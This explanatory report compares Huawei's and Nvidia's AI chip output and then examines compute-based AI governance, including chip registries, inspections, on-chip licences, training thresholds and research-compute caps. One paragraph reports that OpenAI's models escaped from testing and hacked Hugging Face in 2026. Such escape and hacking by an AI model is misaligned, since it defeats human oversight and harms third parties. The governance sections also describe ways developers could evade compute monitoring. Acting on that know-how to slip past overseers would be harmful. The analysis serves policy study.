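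Two Korean professors quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. One recalls that an earlier Chinese DUV machine attracted a lot of attention, but he has yet to hear of it in mass production.

The AI Futures Project expects China to reach commercial EUV production in the late 2030s. China could get there faster because it knows which methods worked for ASML, has hired former ASML employees and can use AI in the research. But it lacks suppliers like Zeiss, and its companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive films even for the main types of DUV machine.

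### Why did Huawei shrink its dies?

If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. An assumed yield of 70% implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to larger dies and compares the results with those at 0.10, the density assumed for a more mature process. The die counts exclude incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

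| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.26 defects/cm² | Good dies at 0.10 defects/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 459 | 321 (70%) | 400 (87%) |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 143 | 51 (35%) | 96 (67%) |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 80 | 14 (18%) | 41 (51%) |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 mm² | 65 | 8 (12%) | 29 (45%) |

Each Ascend accelerator uses two of these dies, so at the higher defect density one wafer yields about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C, but the wafer still yields twice as much working silicon in total. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 because it depends mostly on SMIC, whereas TSMC made many of the 910C's dies.

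SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. With 20,000 of those wafers a month, Huawei could get enough dies for about six million accelerators a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish only 1.5 million in 2026, so logic dies are probably not its main limit.

Other Chinese designers have more trouble getting wafers. Fifteen of them are competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity, which is a more immediate constraint than design skill, according to Liang and Li (2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). SMIC itself expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Che and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Its record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3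 net profit more than doubles*) was about a fifteenth of TSMC's.

### Memory is the tighter limit

*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei ships memory under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and the smaller XMC will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. At 96 gigabytes per chip, that is 23 million gigabytes. Assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, the world's HBM makers sold that much every three days in late 2025.

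Chinese companies covered the shortfall with more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks bought before the American controls of December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It also thinks smugglers bring in some HBM, but it infers the amount from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate "highly speculative".

CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI show it using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best, and other Chinese chip designers will want a growing share of the Chinese supply.

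### Packaging and stacked chips

China is stronger in packaging. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding one die directly onto another. Huawei wants to use this strength to make up for SMIC's larger transistors. Its method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two stacked dies so that more transistors fit into the same footprint.

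Huawei is stacking phone chips first because small dies are more likely to work. If bonding never failed, 49% of two-die stacks would work at a 70% yield, but less than 2% would at the 12% yield of an 800-square-millimetre die. Huawei could improve those odds by testing dies before bonding them, but heat would still be a problem because large AI chips produce far more of it. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack dies made on a much denser process.

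### The Ascend 950 and Huawei's giant systems

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower kind of DRAM instead of HBM, so it is best at processing prompts. The 950DT has HBM and is meant for training and generating answers.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1 petaFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
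| Ascend 950DT | 1 petaFLOPS | 144 GB (or 96 GB) | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 2 petaFLOPS | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 17.5 petaFLOPS | 288 GB | 22 TB/s at launch, 19.2 TB/s since November |

The gap is smaller for text generation than for training. A model with 100 billion 8-bit weights could generate at most 16 tokens a second for one user on Huawei's 950PR and 40 on its 950DT. On Nvidia's Rubin, the limit would be 220 at the launch bandwidth or 192 at the lower bandwidth.

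Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 uses 384 of the older 910Cs and reaches about 300 petaFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia's comparable GB200 system reaches 180 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic with 72 GPUs. The CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as the GB200 system, so it uses up to 2.4 times as much electricity for each operation.

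The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. If Nvidia's rack draws 140 kilowatts and Huawei's system draws 550, their electricity costs about $98,000 and $385,000 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Huawei's 384 accelerators would cost $7.7 million at an assumed $20,000 each. A country with spare power can afford the extra electricity, but Huawei also has to find scarce memory for all those chips.

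Huawei had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The next system, the Atlas 950, should eventually link 8,192 chips, though the machine Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 (董, *华为全联接大会*, 2026). Nvidia gives each chip in a group of 72 a fast path to every other, but Huawei can't do this with 8,192. Data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

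Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 accelerators, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), an interview with Huawei executives. If they are all Ascend 950s, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 200 Nvidia Rubin racks.

CANN, Huawei's software platform, had improved enough by April 2026 to run DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release. Training models on Huawei's chips is harder. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI. Huawei says V4 Flash was partly trained on its chips, Baptista of Reuters reported. CANN may improve faster now that more people work on it. People outside Huawei make up 61% of its developers, according to Huawei figures in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026).

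### How much computing power does Huawei produce?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Half of Huawei's are 950PRs without HBM, and most of the rest are 910Cs with foreign memory. The table converts the output into H100-equivalents.

| Year and memory supply | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 23 million | 3.8% |
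| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 23 million | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because the company publishes no sales figures for each chip. Epoch AI can work from reported revenue for Nvidia, but it has to combine analysts' estimates for Huawei's past sales. Some totals also cover only one model. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for 600,000 chips in 2026, counting only the 910C. Counting dies instead of finished accelerators doubles that number.

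Converting the chips into H100-equivalents adds more uncertainty. On paper, a 910C has about 80% of an H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers put its real performance at 60%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Huawei remains far behind Nvidia under all of these measures.

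### The rush for Ascend chips

Within days of V4's release, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had approached Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026), which cites Reuters. Cloud companies and firms that rent out GPUs were also trying to secure supplies.

Huawei couldn't meet the demand. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for Flash because it was short of high-end computing power. It expected V4 Pro's price to fall once Huawei shipped 950 systems at scale in the second half of the year. In September, Huawei's Eric Xu said supplies of the 950PR were still not very large and the training systems built on the 950DT were still in testing.

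By then the memory shortage had also pushed up prices. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, up 20–50% from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000. At that price, the chip offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but at the new price it offers about half as much.

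### China's own leverage

Beijing protects Huawei from competition by keeping out Nvidia's H20s and most of its H200s. Huawei gains customers who help improve its software, but Chinese labs have fewer chips for research. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, the labs are missing computing power equal to about two-thirds of what Huawei will produce in 2026.

China can also restrict materials that foreign chipmakers need. It has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023, and in April 2025 it added seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets in precise motors, and they use yttrium, one of the seven rare earths, in coatings that protect etching chambers.

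In October 2025 Beijing announced its own version of the American foreign direct product rule. Companies outside China would have needed a licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Chinese officials would have reviewed exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. A month later China suspended the rules for a year, as part of a truce in which the US suspended its restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Washington probably wouldn't have extended its suspension if Beijing had revived its rules.

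The truce suggests that this leverage works, since the US gave up a restriction, at least for a time. But it works best as a threat, because fabs use small amounts of these materials and can stockpile them, and a long cut-off would encourage other countries to build refineries. It would also hurt China's electronics factories, which need memory and processors from South Korea and Taiwan.

### Is the gap closing or widening?

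The case that the gap is closing rests on China's progress at the steps that hold it back most. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei has brought forward its 960DT chip, which has twice the 950's performance, by nine months to early 2027. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12–18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030. Industry observers quoted by Ma in the state-run Global Times say the move to domestic chips is irreversible whatever Washington does.

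The argument that the gap is widening starts with chip performance. Nvidia's best chip has about seven times the 4-bit speed of Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. SMIC can't follow TSMC to denser processes without EUV, so more and more memory will go into chips that do much less computation per gigabyte. Even on optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

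Whether the gap between Huawei and Nvidia narrows or widens depends on which chips are counted. If only chips with Chinese HBM are counted, Huawei's output doubles relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028. But most of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 comes from chips with foreign HBM or no HBM. If Huawei loses access to foreign HBM and stops making chips without HBM, as its roadmap suggests, its total output will hardly grow in those two years, while Nvidia's quadruples. The case that the gap will widen is therefore stronger until at least 2028.

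New machines could change that in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project advises watching whether Chinese fabs use domestic scanners in production and paying little attention to announcements. SMIC using the 20 scanners due in 2027 to make 7nm wafers would be a much more important sign than another EUV prototype.

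## Could control of chips be used to enforce limits on AI training?

Export controls determine which countries can buy accelerators. Governments could also use their power over chips to limit how anyone uses them, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. A developer needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people to build a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard argument for governing AI through chips, which is that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few firms make the chips.

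A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that relatively few large sites still hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, though the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast.

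Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it by unplugging it or refusing to rent it out. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. For example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. American controls have kept most of the best AI chips out of China, but smugglers brought some in, and Chinese companies could legally rent others until November 2026.

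Inspectors can count chips, and chipmakers publish the chips' speeds, but it is harder for outsiders to know how much computing went into one model. In December 2026, Anthropic said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The supply chain is still about as concentrated as it was in 2024. Buyers have more chip designers to choose from, but Google, Amazon and AMD all use TSMC, so governments have hardly any more fabs to watch. Huawei is the main exception, because its chips come from Chinese fabs that other governments can't inspect.

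### How many chips does a large training run need?

Laws often use 10²⁶ operations as the mark of a very large run. The chips it takes depend on

chip-days = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 86,400 seconds)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip keeps up in practice. At 40%, a run on Nvidia H100s with 16-bit numbers takes

10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

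| Chip and number format | Chip-days for 10²⁶ operations | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 720,000 | 7,200 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 165,000 | 1,650 |

Each new generation of chips makes a training run of a fixed size harder to spot. A lab with Rubin chips would need about 100 racks, or 23 if it could train entirely in 8-bit numbers. If each rack drew 200 kilowatts, those 23 would use less than 5 megawatts, a twentieth of the power of the large data centres that Sastry and colleagues had in mind.

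Export controls can't enforce this kind of limit on China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents, which on paper could finish the run in three days. A ban on such runs would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides kept to it.

### How could inspectors keep track of the chips?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips by readiness. The ratings are a rough guide because they come from one computer scientist's reading of published work.

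| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that leave the declared supply chain | Chips sold before it began; what any chip computes | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Inspection of data centres and fabs | Missing or undeclared chips at known sites | Hidden sites; anything between visits | Ready now |
| Reporting by cloud companies | Large customers and long jobs | Labs' own data centres; jobs split between clouds | Ready now, except for identity checks |
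| Checked training logs | Jobs that differ from what the lab declared | Chips left out of the logs | Needs research |
| Meters and licences on the chip | Computing beyond an authorized amount | Older chips; chips made outside the scheme | Needs research |

A registry would resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium. The foundry would give each AI die an identity number, the packager would record which dies went into which accelerator, and every later owner would report when it sells, moves or scraps the chip. Inspectors would compare the totals at each step and look for chips that went missing between steps.

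These accounts would have to be very exact. At the capacity expected for the end of 2026, TSMC's lines would produce about 1.56 million large packages a month, including faulty ones. At that volume, a packager that overstated its failure rate by one percentage point could hide almost 16,000 accelerators a month. If these were Rubins, one month's worth could do 10²⁶ operations in about 46 days with 16-bit numbers. Inspectors would therefore have to watch failed packages being destroyed as well as check the yield figures.

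A new registry would also miss the accelerators already in use, which had the computing power of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to find them. Countries declare their data centres, and foreign inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can work together on one training run.

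Inspections could begin as soon as governments agreed to them, but governments would be reluctant to open military data centres. Barnett points out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Fabs should be easier to inspect than data centres, because there are few of them and satellites can detect the construction of new ones.

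### How could they check what the chips are doing?

Cloud companies already record the chips, hours, power and network use of each job, mainly to bill customers. A reporting rule would require them to verify each customer's identity, add up that customer's chip-hours and alert the government when the total nears a limit. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be about 70 million H100-hours. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

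Software can also help identify AI training jobs. Ansari reports that classifiers recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Customers could also avoid detection by splitting a training run across several cloud companies. Training the open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Cloud companies would have to share customer records to detect this.

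A lab with its own data centre could show that it had no spare capacity for a secret training run by logging every job and saving the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors would choose parts of the logged work, rerun them on a computer that both sides trusted, and check that they got the same weights.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100s. Over 100 days they supply 10 million chip-days, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million. The lab can show that it did no such run by accounting for just over 71% of its chip time. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, it would have to account for about 97%.

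Limits are far harder to enforce if a developer can spread one training run over many sites. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents supply two billion chip-days in 100 days, and 0.15% of that is enough for 10²⁶ operations. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and it isn't clear that the method can keep up with frontier training.

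Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links, while its connection to the outside would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for training. This needs only small changes to existing technology. But new training methods need much less communication between chips, so the limit would have to get stricter over time.

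Features built into the chips could replace some of this inspection. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the code it is running. A lab could use it to prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a certain safety test. In April 2026, according to Ansari, this protection didn't yet work for jobs that ran on several GPUs, so a lab couldn't use it to verify a large training run.

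A renewable licence would let a regulator stop a chip as well as check it. The chip sends the regulator a random number, and the regulator signs a licence containing that number and a limit on computing. The chip verifies the signature, counts its operations and stops when it reaches the limit. Its owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence must contain a new number. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

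Licences of this kind are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, a regulator could start relying on the feature sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate security processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed that option as needing research.

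### Would the controls do more harm than good?

**Privacy.** Reports and logs would tell officials what companies are working on, and a leak could expose trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing to limit the damage. That works well with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, because only a few companies come near it. If regulators have to lower the limit until it covers a few hundred chips, they will also monitor universities and ordinary businesses.

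**Security flaws.** Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, the protected area on Intel's processors. Anyone who stole a regulator's signing key could issue their own licences, and attackers who disabled its servers could stop chips from renewing theirs. Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as cheating is more expensive than complying and a government that tampers with its chips leaves traces inspectors can find. That is a good answer to physical attacks, since even a rich state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, but a weaker one to a design flaw or a backdoor added at the fab, which would affect every chip.

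**Abuse of power.** A government that can withhold licences could use them against critics, competitors or foreign countries. A remote off-switch under American control would give Washington power over every country that imports the chips. Several governments could share the signing key so none could act alone, but nobody has built such a system. Inspections carry less of this risk because an inspector can report a violation but can't switch anything off.

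Foreign buyers may avoid chips that another government can monitor or disable. Chinese authorities raised this concern about Nvidia's H20 in 2025, and sales never recovered. The circuits needed for monitoring or disabling would take up little of the chip, so distrust would probably cost Nvidia more than making them. A treaty could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same features in Huawei's chips, which an American law couldn't do.

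### What do efficiency gains do to a fixed limit?

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. These thresholds assume that compute is a fair guide to what a model can do, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate,

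operations needed after t years = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 810 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 135 |

The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies shows how quickly a limit can become outdated. The 758 H100s it allows without a licence would now need more than ten years to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. If training became six times more efficient each year, then in two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in three and a half months.

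How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. A drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would take about 25 months at the lowest rate, 15 months at a sixfold rate and seven months at the highest.

Small secret projects may gain less than these figures suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, mixture-of-experts models reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one. A secret project would also have to learn about methods that the leading labs keep to themselves.

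Fixed compute thresholds are already missing important models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some far fewer. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that recent gains had come largely from better algorithms and that policy should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

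In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the announcement "really bad news" for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's most powerful models may have used more compute, since the statement covers only "most" of them. If so, a limit of 10²⁶ could cover the largest models but miss slightly smaller ones that are nearly as capable.

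In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't apply, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a compute threshold. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

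Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The change would offset about 15 months of gains at a sixfold yearly rate. It would still miss some strong models, such as DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the proposed limit.

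Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. A lab could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that falls under the threshold. It could also fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, or have a model use more compute when it answers. A rule that counts only the compute in the released model's training run would miss these methods.

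Thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies to examine first, because they are simple and exempt nearly everyone. Regulators would have to lower them often and also test the models, since a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

### Should governments keep the supply chain concentrated?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to impose such a halt, including chips becoming widespread, training being spread over many sites, and states refusing inspections. Several would be hard or impossible to reverse. Once a dangerous model exists, for example, nobody can prove that every copy is gone, and a few GPUs may be enough to run it.

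Barnett therefore wants governments to preserve the concentrated supply chain even if they see no need for a halt today. They would limit exports of chipmaking equipment to places likely to accept future inspections, so that fewer countries could make advanced chips. They would also encourage small users to rent chips from large clouds instead of buying them. Because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, Barnett argues for acting early and describes the present costs as relatively small.

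That description leaves out the danger of depending on Taiwan, and the higher prices and longer waits that buyers face when suppliers have few competitors. Very strict controls could also defeat their own purpose by speeding up a rival country's efforts to make its own chips, as happens in a game-theoretic model Ansari describes. China's efforts began well before the controls.

Barnett's plan doesn't require all the fabs to stay in Taiwan, however. New plants in Arizona and Japan would still be in countries that might accept inspections, so governments can spread production without giving up much control. Barnett's advice to sell fewer chips directly to small buyers is harder to defend, since it would strengthen the cloud companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

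Efficiency gains are a more serious problem for the plan than new fabs. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect commercial EUV production in China until the late 2030s, so the chip supply could still be concentrated when licensed chips become common. By then, training a dangerous model might take very few chips. Barnett accepts this and would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to spread over many sites. Governments would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips, perhaps through regular interviews. Monitoring researchers is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it could become useless if AI systems did the research themselves.

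### Which American proposals rely on chips?

Three bills in Congress would set up a federal regulator for advanced AI, and none had become law by early December 2026. Two of them rely mainly on checking the models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

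The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, goes further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a company's models improve or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest input to count. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and if efficiency gains let developers do six times as much with the same compute each year, they could do about 15 times as much with it by then.

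In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that doesn't depend on chips. Labs would agree not to cross certain levels of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in response but warned that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a lab could also cheat by making a very capable model avoid the letter Z, which would worsen its score on ordinary text.

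The proposal that depends most directly on chips would limit how much of a company's compute goes into research on stronger models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company record the GPU-hours and purpose of every job. An independent auditor would check the records, and the company would publish the totals. In their example, the share of compute used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed chips go to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

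A California bill introduced on 7 December, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research and development and set minimum spending on safety, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Efficiency gains weaken a cap on research compute less than a limit on single runs, because labs also need compute to discover those gains. A cap also works with less exact audits. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra safeguards, even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, 6% is 300,000, enough for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in ten days. An auditor with that margin of error couldn't enforce a ban on such runs but could easily tell whether research took 20% of the company's compute or 66%.

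People would argue more about what counts as research than about the arithmetic. A company might call an experiment safety work when it also made the model more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases towards the cap, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI. This approach makes cheating harder but could discourage some useful safety research.

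A percentage cap also loosens as companies buy more chips. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3, but a company that doubled its total compute every year would make up that reduction in less than two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit total compute.
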